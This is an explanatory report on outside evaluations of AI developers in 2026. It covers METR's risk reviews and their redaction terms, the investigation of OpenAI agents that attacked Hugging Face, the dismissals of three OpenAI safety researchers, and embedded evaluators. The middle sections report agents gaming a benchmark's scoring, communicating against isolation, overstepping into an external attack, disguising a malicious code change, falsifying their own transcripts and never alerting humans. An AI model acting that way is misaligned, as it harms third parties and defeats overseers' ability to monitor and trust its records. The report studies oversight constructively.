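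METR achieved this two months later for its *Frontier Risk Report*. Four companies took part, and none had the right to approve the report. But in June, METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR negotiated its terms separately for each project, so a reader has to check the terms of each publication to know what the company could have stopped.

### The design of the *Frontier Risk Report*

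In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR said it aimed to produce the first comprehensive assessments of the near-term risk across the industry that people lose control of advanced AI. The pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR assessed how each company used AI internally, including models the company had not released. A company can use a powerful model for months before anyone outside hears of it. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in August Anthropic disclosed an internal model it had no plans to release.

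Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information about how the company used AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report from those and public sources. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments, but the companies could not reject the text.

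METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small one at the time, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to detect or stop it. It expected this to become substantially easier for them in the following months.

The companies gave up control over METR's conclusions but kept control over much of its evidence, because they could redact or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. The redaction statement at the top of the report therefore may not cover everything of interest that the companies removed. They removed several details that supported METR's main claims,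 which METR did not think important enough to mention.

### Silent withdrawal

Each company could also leave the pilot for any reason, without METR telling anyone, until it approved the use of its non-public information. A company could therefore see its private report before deciding whether to leave.

This could make the public report too reassuring. Suppose, for illustration, that ten companies join such an assessment and three of them have a serious weakness in how they control their agents. The evaluator finds all three weaknesses and describes each in a private report. Two of the weak companies then leave, as does one of the seven sound companies, because its lawyers are nervous. The public report now covers seven companies, one of which has a serious weakness. Even if every sentence in the report is true, a reader would put the rate at one in seven, or about 14%, when it is three in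 ten, or 30%, among the companies assessed.

If the evaluator could say that three unnamed companies had left, readers would not know why, but they could work out that between one and four of the original ten had a serious weakness. When companies can leave silently, readers don't know how many there were originally, so they can't work out that range.

METR named four participants and did not say that any others had joined and left, but under these terms readers would not expect to be told if they had. The right to leave can also matter when a company stays, because an evaluator who argues too hard about a redaction may lose everything the company contributed. Anonymity probably makes leaving less attractive, since a company with an embarrassing weakness can stay in the report without being identified. The public then learns about the weakness but not which company has it.

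METR said it had offered silent withdrawal because its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. For the same reason, it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not solidly defend and that had little to do with its main assessment.

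Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary caution, and an evaluator with no relationships to protect might have done the same. The lack of comparisons is a bigger loss. A customer or government choosing between two developers would like to know which controls its agents better, and METR was unusually well placed to tell them. However, a company that expected to come last might never have joined if METR had planned to publish comparisons.

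METR stood by its conclusions despite these compromises, but acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. It disclosed enough about the compromises for readers to judge how far to trust the result.

### The reviews of autumn 2026

In its next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. METR published a review of that section on 20 October. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* has an item headed "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", which probably refers to this review. If so, the review fits the pattern of METR's earlier ones.

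On 5 November, METR published a review of the August report's section on automated research and its own assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic supplied METR with internal data over about 11 weeks and let it interview employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate was very uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, gives its range as about 1.3 to 3 times.

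Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a redaction statement very different from the one in May. METR could share its broadest conclusions freely, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for them. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even the table was difficult to provide, because METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what they hid.

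Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would show rivals how to go faster and worsen the risks that worried METR. He also called the information commercially sensitive.

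Both reasons are plausible, and either could justify the same redactions. A technique that doubles the speed of research is dangerous to spread if faster progress is dangerous, and it is also worth a lot of money to the company that keeps it. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. It is unclear whether this made the company more or less willing to publish the evidence, because fast progress may appeal to investors but alarm regulators. An outsider cannot tell how much of the redacted evidence Anthropic would have published if it had no competitors.

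The other November document contains more direct evidence that the public and private accounts differed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes the judgement of METR, which had read both versions of the August report, that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's commentary and so a weaker source, gives the wording. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

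The public sentence may well have been true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily imagine 1.5, and would not guess that the company thought it might already have passed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Someone who read only the public report could not have noticed the problem, because nothing in the sentence showed that information was missing.

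METR could report that the public version was misleading, but the redactions limited how precisely it could state its own estimates. It also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret it. Redactions do more harm when the evidence is ambiguous, because experts who might reasonably disagree with METR's summary need to see the evidence to assess it.

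Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had made a related argument in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She warned against moving too quickly to outside "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She thinks nobody can develop safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgement. Readers can learn from a redaction statement that an evaluator's judgement rests on hidden evidence, but other researchers can't use the statement to improve on that judgement.

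### Whom the reviews serve

Some critics think that voluntary reviews mainly serve the companies. A reader commenting on METR's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report* praised METR's work but argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. A Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

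A company can gain from a review, even a critical one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that METR staff would work inside the company, mentioned METR's earlier reviews and said that Anthropic wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions. Having an outside reviewer makes a company look more trustworthy, and few customers will read far enough to learn that the reviewer thought the evidence was inadequate.

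METR defends the pilot partly by comparing it with earlier evaluations, which it said gave it less access to non-public information and less editorial independence. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR told supporters that this greater access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR has an interest in telling supporters that its work succeeds, but its record somewhat supports the claim. It got Anthropic to correct a statement about training, published a finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and told the public that another report understated how fast research was moving. People relying on public documents could not have done the first or the last of these.

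METR has also asked for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public. In October it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, allow timely publication of assessments, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

None of these proposals would change who commissions the review, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could. Its members have no financial stake in the company, and it has the authority to request an outside review of the risk report. The trust had not requested one for the August report when thezvi wrote *Anthropic Risk Report*, which recommends that it do so next time. The trust could choose a reviewer whom Anthropic's managers would not have picked, though that reviewer would still need the managers' cooperation to see the evidence.

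## The investigation of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, and the dismissals that followed

METR and Anthropic arranged their reviews before METR began reading. But after an unexpected incident, outsiders have to ask the company involved for evidence it already holds, and the company has to decide quickly how much to show them. OpenAI faced this decision in July 2026, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

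Between 7 and 13 July, OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program by using one particular flaw. The ExploitGym paper estimates that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software store they all used. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for clues about how ExploitGym scored its tasks.

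On 28 July METR called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log cases of misbehaviour and let outsiders investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own findings. OpenAI reached an agreement with METR the next day. METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, to join them. The three started work at OpenAI that evening.

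### The questions OpenAI allowed

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. They could ask which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the last question, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour.

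In its July post, METR had suggested also asking whether an incident of this kind belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The agreement excluded all three questions, as well as the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes.

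Most of the excluded questions were about OpenAI's conduct, while the question OpenAI added could shift some of the blame to a test that other people had designed. OpenAI had an interest in both choices, but there were also good reasons for them. The investigators initially had two days, which is far too little time to work out how training shaped a model. The added question was also worth asking, because the impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating.

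OpenAI also chose the start and end dates. It said it chose 26 June as the start because a model first gained administrator access to the shared software store that day, and 13 July as the end because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. METR found support for the end date in the transcripts (the records of what each agent did and thought) and in Hugging Face's own account, but did not check the start date because that was out of scope. OpenAI said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

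This limit on dates weakened a finding about events inside the period, because METR couldn't check whether agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator permissions that probably would have let them delete or change messages. METR thought it unlikely that they had done so, but had no transcripts from those days.

### Payment and access

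Following its usual policy, METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000. METR's dependence on this access probably mattered more than its value as a gift. The investigators needed AI agents to read the transcripts, which were often millions of tokens long, and OpenAI decided how fast those agents could run. It raised the limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. It also switched off safeguards that had blocked some of the work.

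The investigators mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Its analysis was often too charitable to the agents. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as something harmless. The agent that analysed this didn't clearly say that it was malicious and deceptive. METR did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have caught any lies.

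Nearly all the other agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use at all. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may well have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could rerun the model under different conditions to see what had caused its behaviour.

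The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so they asked for data, which OpenAI's staff found and supplied. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom METR described as forthcoming. These conversations were important because outsiders without direct access need someone inside the company to tell them what data exists.

### How the missing transcripts arrived

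OpenAI originally planned one visit, but invited the investigators back twice. They spent about six days on its premises in total.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A minority of the activity related to the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly complete for the period in scope |

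OpenAI had selected the early transcripts by searching for signs of an intrusion. On the first visit it supplied a partial copy of the message board, and the full copy arrived late on the last day. On 3 August METR asked for broader data but offered to continue with what it had if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted, saying it would need much more time to collect the rest.

The investigators then tested how much of the relevant activity was missing from their transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three of those agents. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the investigators had roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It told them this on 12 August and invited them back to examine a larger set.

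On the third visit, the investigators repeated their test on 100 new messages and connected 99 of them to an agent in their transcripts. Some transcripts still broke off early or had pieces missing, so METR estimated that they covered a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had.

The investigators discovered from the additional transcripts, only on their third visit, that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts to show one command while a different one ran. They found this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases they saw were small and obvious tests, but the falsification matters to anyone who relies on such records to supervise AI. If METR had published after the second visit, it could have accurately warned readers that most of the evidence was missing,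 but neither METR nor its readers would have known about the falsified records.

OpenAI deserves credit for reporting how incomplete its first data were and then supplying more. It could have stopped after the second visit without breaking the agreement. METR's right to describe the scope and terms may have helped, since a report openly based on less than a third of the evidence would have convinced few people.

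### Redactions and edits

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms. METR submitted its first report on 1 August and published the final one on 26 August. In between, OpenAI sent comments or redactions four times.

The most visible restriction was on quoting the agents' chains of thought. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from them. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public report, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased some of the others, marking each paraphrase and saying in some places that it was unsure what the original meant. Readers of the public report can't check the paraphrases against the original passages.

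OpenAI also removed some figures, part of an explanation of how the transcripts lost data, and some context on how it had trained and used the internal model. METR marked these cuts in the text, and a statement at the top of the report covers any other redactions.

According to the statement, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions, but those conclusions answer only the questions in scope. Details of how OpenAI trained the internal model would be central to a report on why it misbehaved, yet METR can truthfully treat them as unimportant in a report that excludes that subject. A company that narrows the questions therefore also reduces the number of redactions an evaluator has to call important.

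OpenAI's comments went beyond redaction. METR says it made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response, but it does not say which passages changed. Some of these edits surely improved the report, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems and the investigators had made mistakes, such as misunderstanding the name of one of the most active agents until their third visit. But a change in emphasis can make a finding look less serious without removing any facts, and a redaction statement doesn't cover such changes. METR published only the final text and a timeline of the drafts, whereas for its March review of Anthropic it had also published an earlier version.

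### Whether the investigation was independent

Some readers argued that METR should not have called the investigation independent. They thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow, and pointed out that OpenAI could redact the text and decide whether to invite the same people after the next incident. One suggested that METR should have withdrawn publicly once it learned what it could not see. Another wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which does not need an airline's consent to investigate a crash.

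METR admitted that worry about future invitations had affected its judgement calls. It said it was worried because it relies on good relationships with companies and does not want to punish those that voluntarily share bad news. The first reason concerns METR's own position, but the second could serve the public even if METR were never invited again, because a company that suffers for its openness may not disclose its next incident. METR stood by its conclusions and thought the exercise set an excellent precedent.

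The published findings are good evidence that OpenAI did not turn the report into publicity. The investigators wrote that agents joined the attack knowing it was outside their task, that more than 90% of those already active on the board took part, and that none tried to alert a human. If OpenAI had used its redactions to protect its reputation, it would have tried to remove some of these findings.

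In July, according to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. This was arguably worse for OpenAI, because agents that try to deceive an evaluation are harder to test than agents that try to copy the answers.

Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigators, later credited METR with revealing the scale of the incident, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He had lost his job by then and was not neutral, but he had seen both OpenAI's work and the investigators'. It is hard to say how much OpenAI would have disclosed without METR. OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The investigation partly informed that report, but the investigators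 did not see it in advance or check its claims.

If METR had withdrawn publicly, it would have drawn attention to OpenAI's restrictions but lost most of these findings. METR seems to have been right to stay, because it could describe the restrictions anyway. However, the critics are right about the subjects that OpenAI kept out of the investigation. METR could reach its own conclusions about what the agents did, but could not investigate how OpenAI had trained, supervised or contained them.

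Readers can easily miss this difference when OpenAI cites the assessment. In a follow-up letter to OpenAI, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, notes that the company had cited the METR and Redwood assessment, among other material, in response to an earlier request for information. Congress can learn a lot about the attack from the assessment, but not whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate.

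The investigators had their own interests in the outcome. Greenblatt had publicly urged an investigation, and during the summer he had drafted a proposal asking companies not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article. A damaging finding could have helped his case. His interest conflicted with METR's interest in future invitations, but the two didn't necessarily cancel out. He was also an obvious person to hire, because few people outside the companies know as much about the subject.

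### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

People inside OpenAI had disagreed about how much access METR should get. OpenAI told the Journal that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR would get too little access. OpenAI agreed to a limited inquiry and put him on the team that worked with the investigators.

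Korbak and a colleague, Mikita Balesni, had led an influential 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought. Jasmine Wang, a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, was a co-author. In August 2026 Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a proposal similar to Greenblatt's. According to Hindustan Times, Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

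On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company began looking for the source of a leak. Its security staff called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages in chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker.

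About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Journal first reported them.

All three deny that they shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

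### The researchers' account

The researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees on 8 October. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they denied leaking to The Information and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

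By their accounts, OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and never put this in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as suggesting he had leaked its intellectual property. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, he believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

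Wang's case involved an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, she says, reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

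### OpenAI's account

OpenAI answered on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and its investigation had uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct.

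OpenAI had a real secret to protect, because the design of a leading model is worth a great deal to competitors. Even Anthropic, which was about to give METR far wider access, told its staff not to share model architectures with METR. Unapproved disappearing messages are also a reasonable concern in a leak inquiry, because the employer can't tell what they contained. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and many people there do use them, but deleted messages can't be used to clear him either.

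The researchers' public criticism doesn't explain very well why OpenAI chose these three, since the company had evidently tolerated a good deal of dissent. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces a post in which Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of the staff of the leading AI companies. In another post, Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

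Contact with outside evaluators is a more plausible factor. OpenAI denied dismissing people for raising safety concerns, but it did not deny that contact with an outside safety researcher was part of the case. The spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal and that this was not the only reason for the dismissals, which implies that it was one of them. OpenAI may have objected only to the use of Signal, or to information it believes the researchers passed on. Either way, an employee who wants to keep her job would learn that talking to an evaluator is risky.

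### What is not public

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was. It said it generally keeps employment matters private. Employers often have good legal reasons for this, and describing a leaked design could spread the leak. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and decided how much to reveal. It also had an interest in limiting what auditors learned, so its word is weak evidence when nobody independent has publicly confirmed it. The researchers have their reputations to protect, and nobody has confirmed their account of the private meetings either.

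According to thezvi, most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. In April 2024 the company dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. thezvi notes that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly which action it was dismissing him for, and that this made the company look worse. OpenAI may therefore have decided to say less this time. This record is a reason to ask OpenAI for evidence, but it does not show what happened in 2026.

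A confidential review by someone outside OpenAI's management could resolve some of this. The reviewer could read the investigation file and the policies and then say, without revealing any design, whether the breach was serious and whether OpenAI had treated similar breaches the same way. The reviewer couldn't recover the messages that disappeared, though.

### Work with outside evaluators after the dismissals

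The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its public commitment to place outside auditors inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion with safety researchers elsewhere. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with the main recommendations, though thezvi points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it.

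The request for rules is the easiest to check. Employees need to know which channels they may use, who can authorise a conversation, and whether an earlier authorisation will protect them if the company later decides they said too much. Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt, and Korbak says talking to METR was his job, yet neither could predict what OpenAI would consider too much. Korbak was still calling for such rules when the Journal published its account on 23 October.

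The effect on other staff could be larger than the loss of three people. Korbak told the Journal that colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang as worrying that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". These are their own impressions, and OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside groups. But METR's investigation in August relied on OpenAI staff to explain the data and answer questions on short notice. An evaluator with the same formal access would learn much less if staff feared that their answers could get them fired.

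OpenAI did not publicly end its relationship with METR. It said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, while negotiations over embedded evaluators continued. On 22 October OpenAI and METR published their accounts of the summer pilot on OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. Because the pilot took place before the dismissals, the publication of these accounts shows that OpenAI still let METR report on finished work, but not that it was willing to start new work on equally good terms.

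METR has since hired Greenblatt, according to Hindustan Times. If METR wants him on its next investigation at OpenAI, the company will have to decide whether to admit someone its security staff reportedly suspected of the leak.

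## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The investigators who examined the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and could ask only questions the company had agreed to. On 12 September 2026, less than three weeks after they published their report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that AI companies should slow down. In it, he committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators on a more permanent basis, with access close to an employee's. According to Reuters, he wrote that these embedded evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee-like access" the same day, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

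At the end of the month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement between President Trump and leading AI executives. The signatories promised independent evaluation but did not say how it should work, so the companies and the evaluators had to negotiate the terms themselves. The evaluators had little to bargain with except their reputations and the companies' public promises.

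### What an embedded evaluator can see

Outside testers mostly see the model itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), for example, OpenAI says it gave outside assessors of its model o3 some early versions from training and the candidates for final release. Testers can learn from these how the model responds to their questions, but not what happens when the company runs thousands of agents on its own network, or whether anyone reads the alerts when an agent misbehaves.

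*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that embedded evaluators examine at least how the developer monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training. If an agent tries to copy a password, an evaluator inside the company can check whether the monitor detected the attempt, who received the alert, how long they took to read it, and whether the password would have worked. An outside tester could at best show that the model sometimes tries to copy passwords.

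An evaluator who works on the premises can also follow up unexpected findings more easily. If she finds a gap in the records, she can ask the engineer who built the system, and the company can show her material it would never send to another organisation. After an incident, an evaluator who already knows the systems can start investigating sooner.

Charnock and colleagues trace the practice to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. They count the Hugging Face investigation as the next such assessment. Both assessments were short and narrow, and Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment instead, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. They also think a developer should provide whatever an evaluator asks for unless the developer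 has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell the evaluator the reason.

### Accenture and Faculty

In September Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, an AI business Accenture had bought earlier that year, would lead the work. It would attack Claude to find weaknesses, check whether the models behave as intended, and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

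Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic would also pay Accenture directly for the evaluation. The joint group is probably the more serious conflict. A fixed fee is the same whatever Faculty finds, but the joint group will presumably earn less if Faculty reports that Claude is unsafe and customers believe it.

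A group of evaluators published an open letter that month setting out their minimum conditions for embedded work. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter calls for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access to the companies, and be protected from retaliation. It also argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial ties to the company they assess, a condition that Accenture does not appear to meet.

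The evaluators behind the letter had a stake in this condition, because most evaluators are small nonprofits and it would keep large consultancies out of their field. That doesn't make it a bad rule, and some signatories had no such stake. But few organisations have enough staff to examine a company of Anthropic's size, and many of those that do probably buy from it or sell to it.

Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. According to Clubic, Anthropic thinks a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for the work, and it was discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports, "so independence and transparency are critical". In these statements, neither Anthropic nor Warner addressed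 the joint business group.

In October Anthropic set out its own test of independence, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly pass this test, because it is very large and has many other clients. But a firm that doesn't depend on a partner can still have a lot to lose by offending it. The letter's condition covers that situation, but Anthropic's test probably doesn't.

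### The dispute over editorial control

Amodei had promised publication without editorial control, but two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications. They said the companies feared that embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. One of them said the companies were also discussing having their own employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

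Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said the account did not accurately characterise *all* of its discussions, which leaves open that it was accurate about some. It said it had made clear to evaluators it had worked with before that they would control their methods, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluator firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports while the firms learned how its models operate and established a working relationship with it.

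Requiring Anthropic's approval for new firms' reports lets it block a conclusion that is accurate and contains no secrets. Anthropic has some reason to treat new firms differently, because it can't yet know whether they will keep a secret or understand what they see. But a right to redact would protect the secrets, and a right to comment would deal with the mistakes. New firms are also the evaluators least able to resist Anthropic, because they need a good first report to win better terms.

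OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If nearly everything an evaluator learns on the premises is confidential, such a clause gives the company almost as much control as a right of approval would.

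The negotiators faced a difficulty because the same fact can be both a valuable trade secret and important evidence about risk, as METR's reviews of Anthropic had already shown. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, saw a problem with access itself. She told Reuters that evaluators have a privilege and that "whether explicitly or implicitly, they know that it comes at a cost".

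### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. It also described three tiers of outside evaluator:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What Anthropic grants for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
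| 3 | Close to an employee's | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said that after the review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish. According to a Reuters story on Channel NewsAsia, Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage and gave those evaluators more limited rights.

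Anthropic still decides who enters each tier and who moves up. It compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admitted that the comparison was imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't choose or remove its examiners.

Anthropic's next choice of evaluator may test its rule on independence. The company was in early talks with Hugging Face, which Nvidia had agreed to buy. Nvidia has invested in Anthropic and supplies chips to the industry, so Hugging Face would be evaluating a developer in which its parent company had a stake. Hugging Face's staff may know more than most about what misbehaving agents can do, because they have been affected by them.

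METR's six evaluators have company computers, office space, and tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists three exceptions: customer data, material covered by legal privilege, and details of the models' architecture. This is much better access than investigators had at OpenAI in August, when they had to ask staff for each set of data, because Anthropic employees can tell METR about problems it didn't know to ask about.

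The exceptions are reasonable, but two of them, for legal privilege and model architecture, could matter to a risk assessment. If lawyers lead the company's response to an incident, some of the frankest accounts of what went wrong may be privileged. Architecture matters because some designs make a model's reasoning harder for people to read, which was the subject of the leak inquiry at OpenAI. Anthropic worries that METR's staff may also work with its competitors, but says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, when the stakes justify it.

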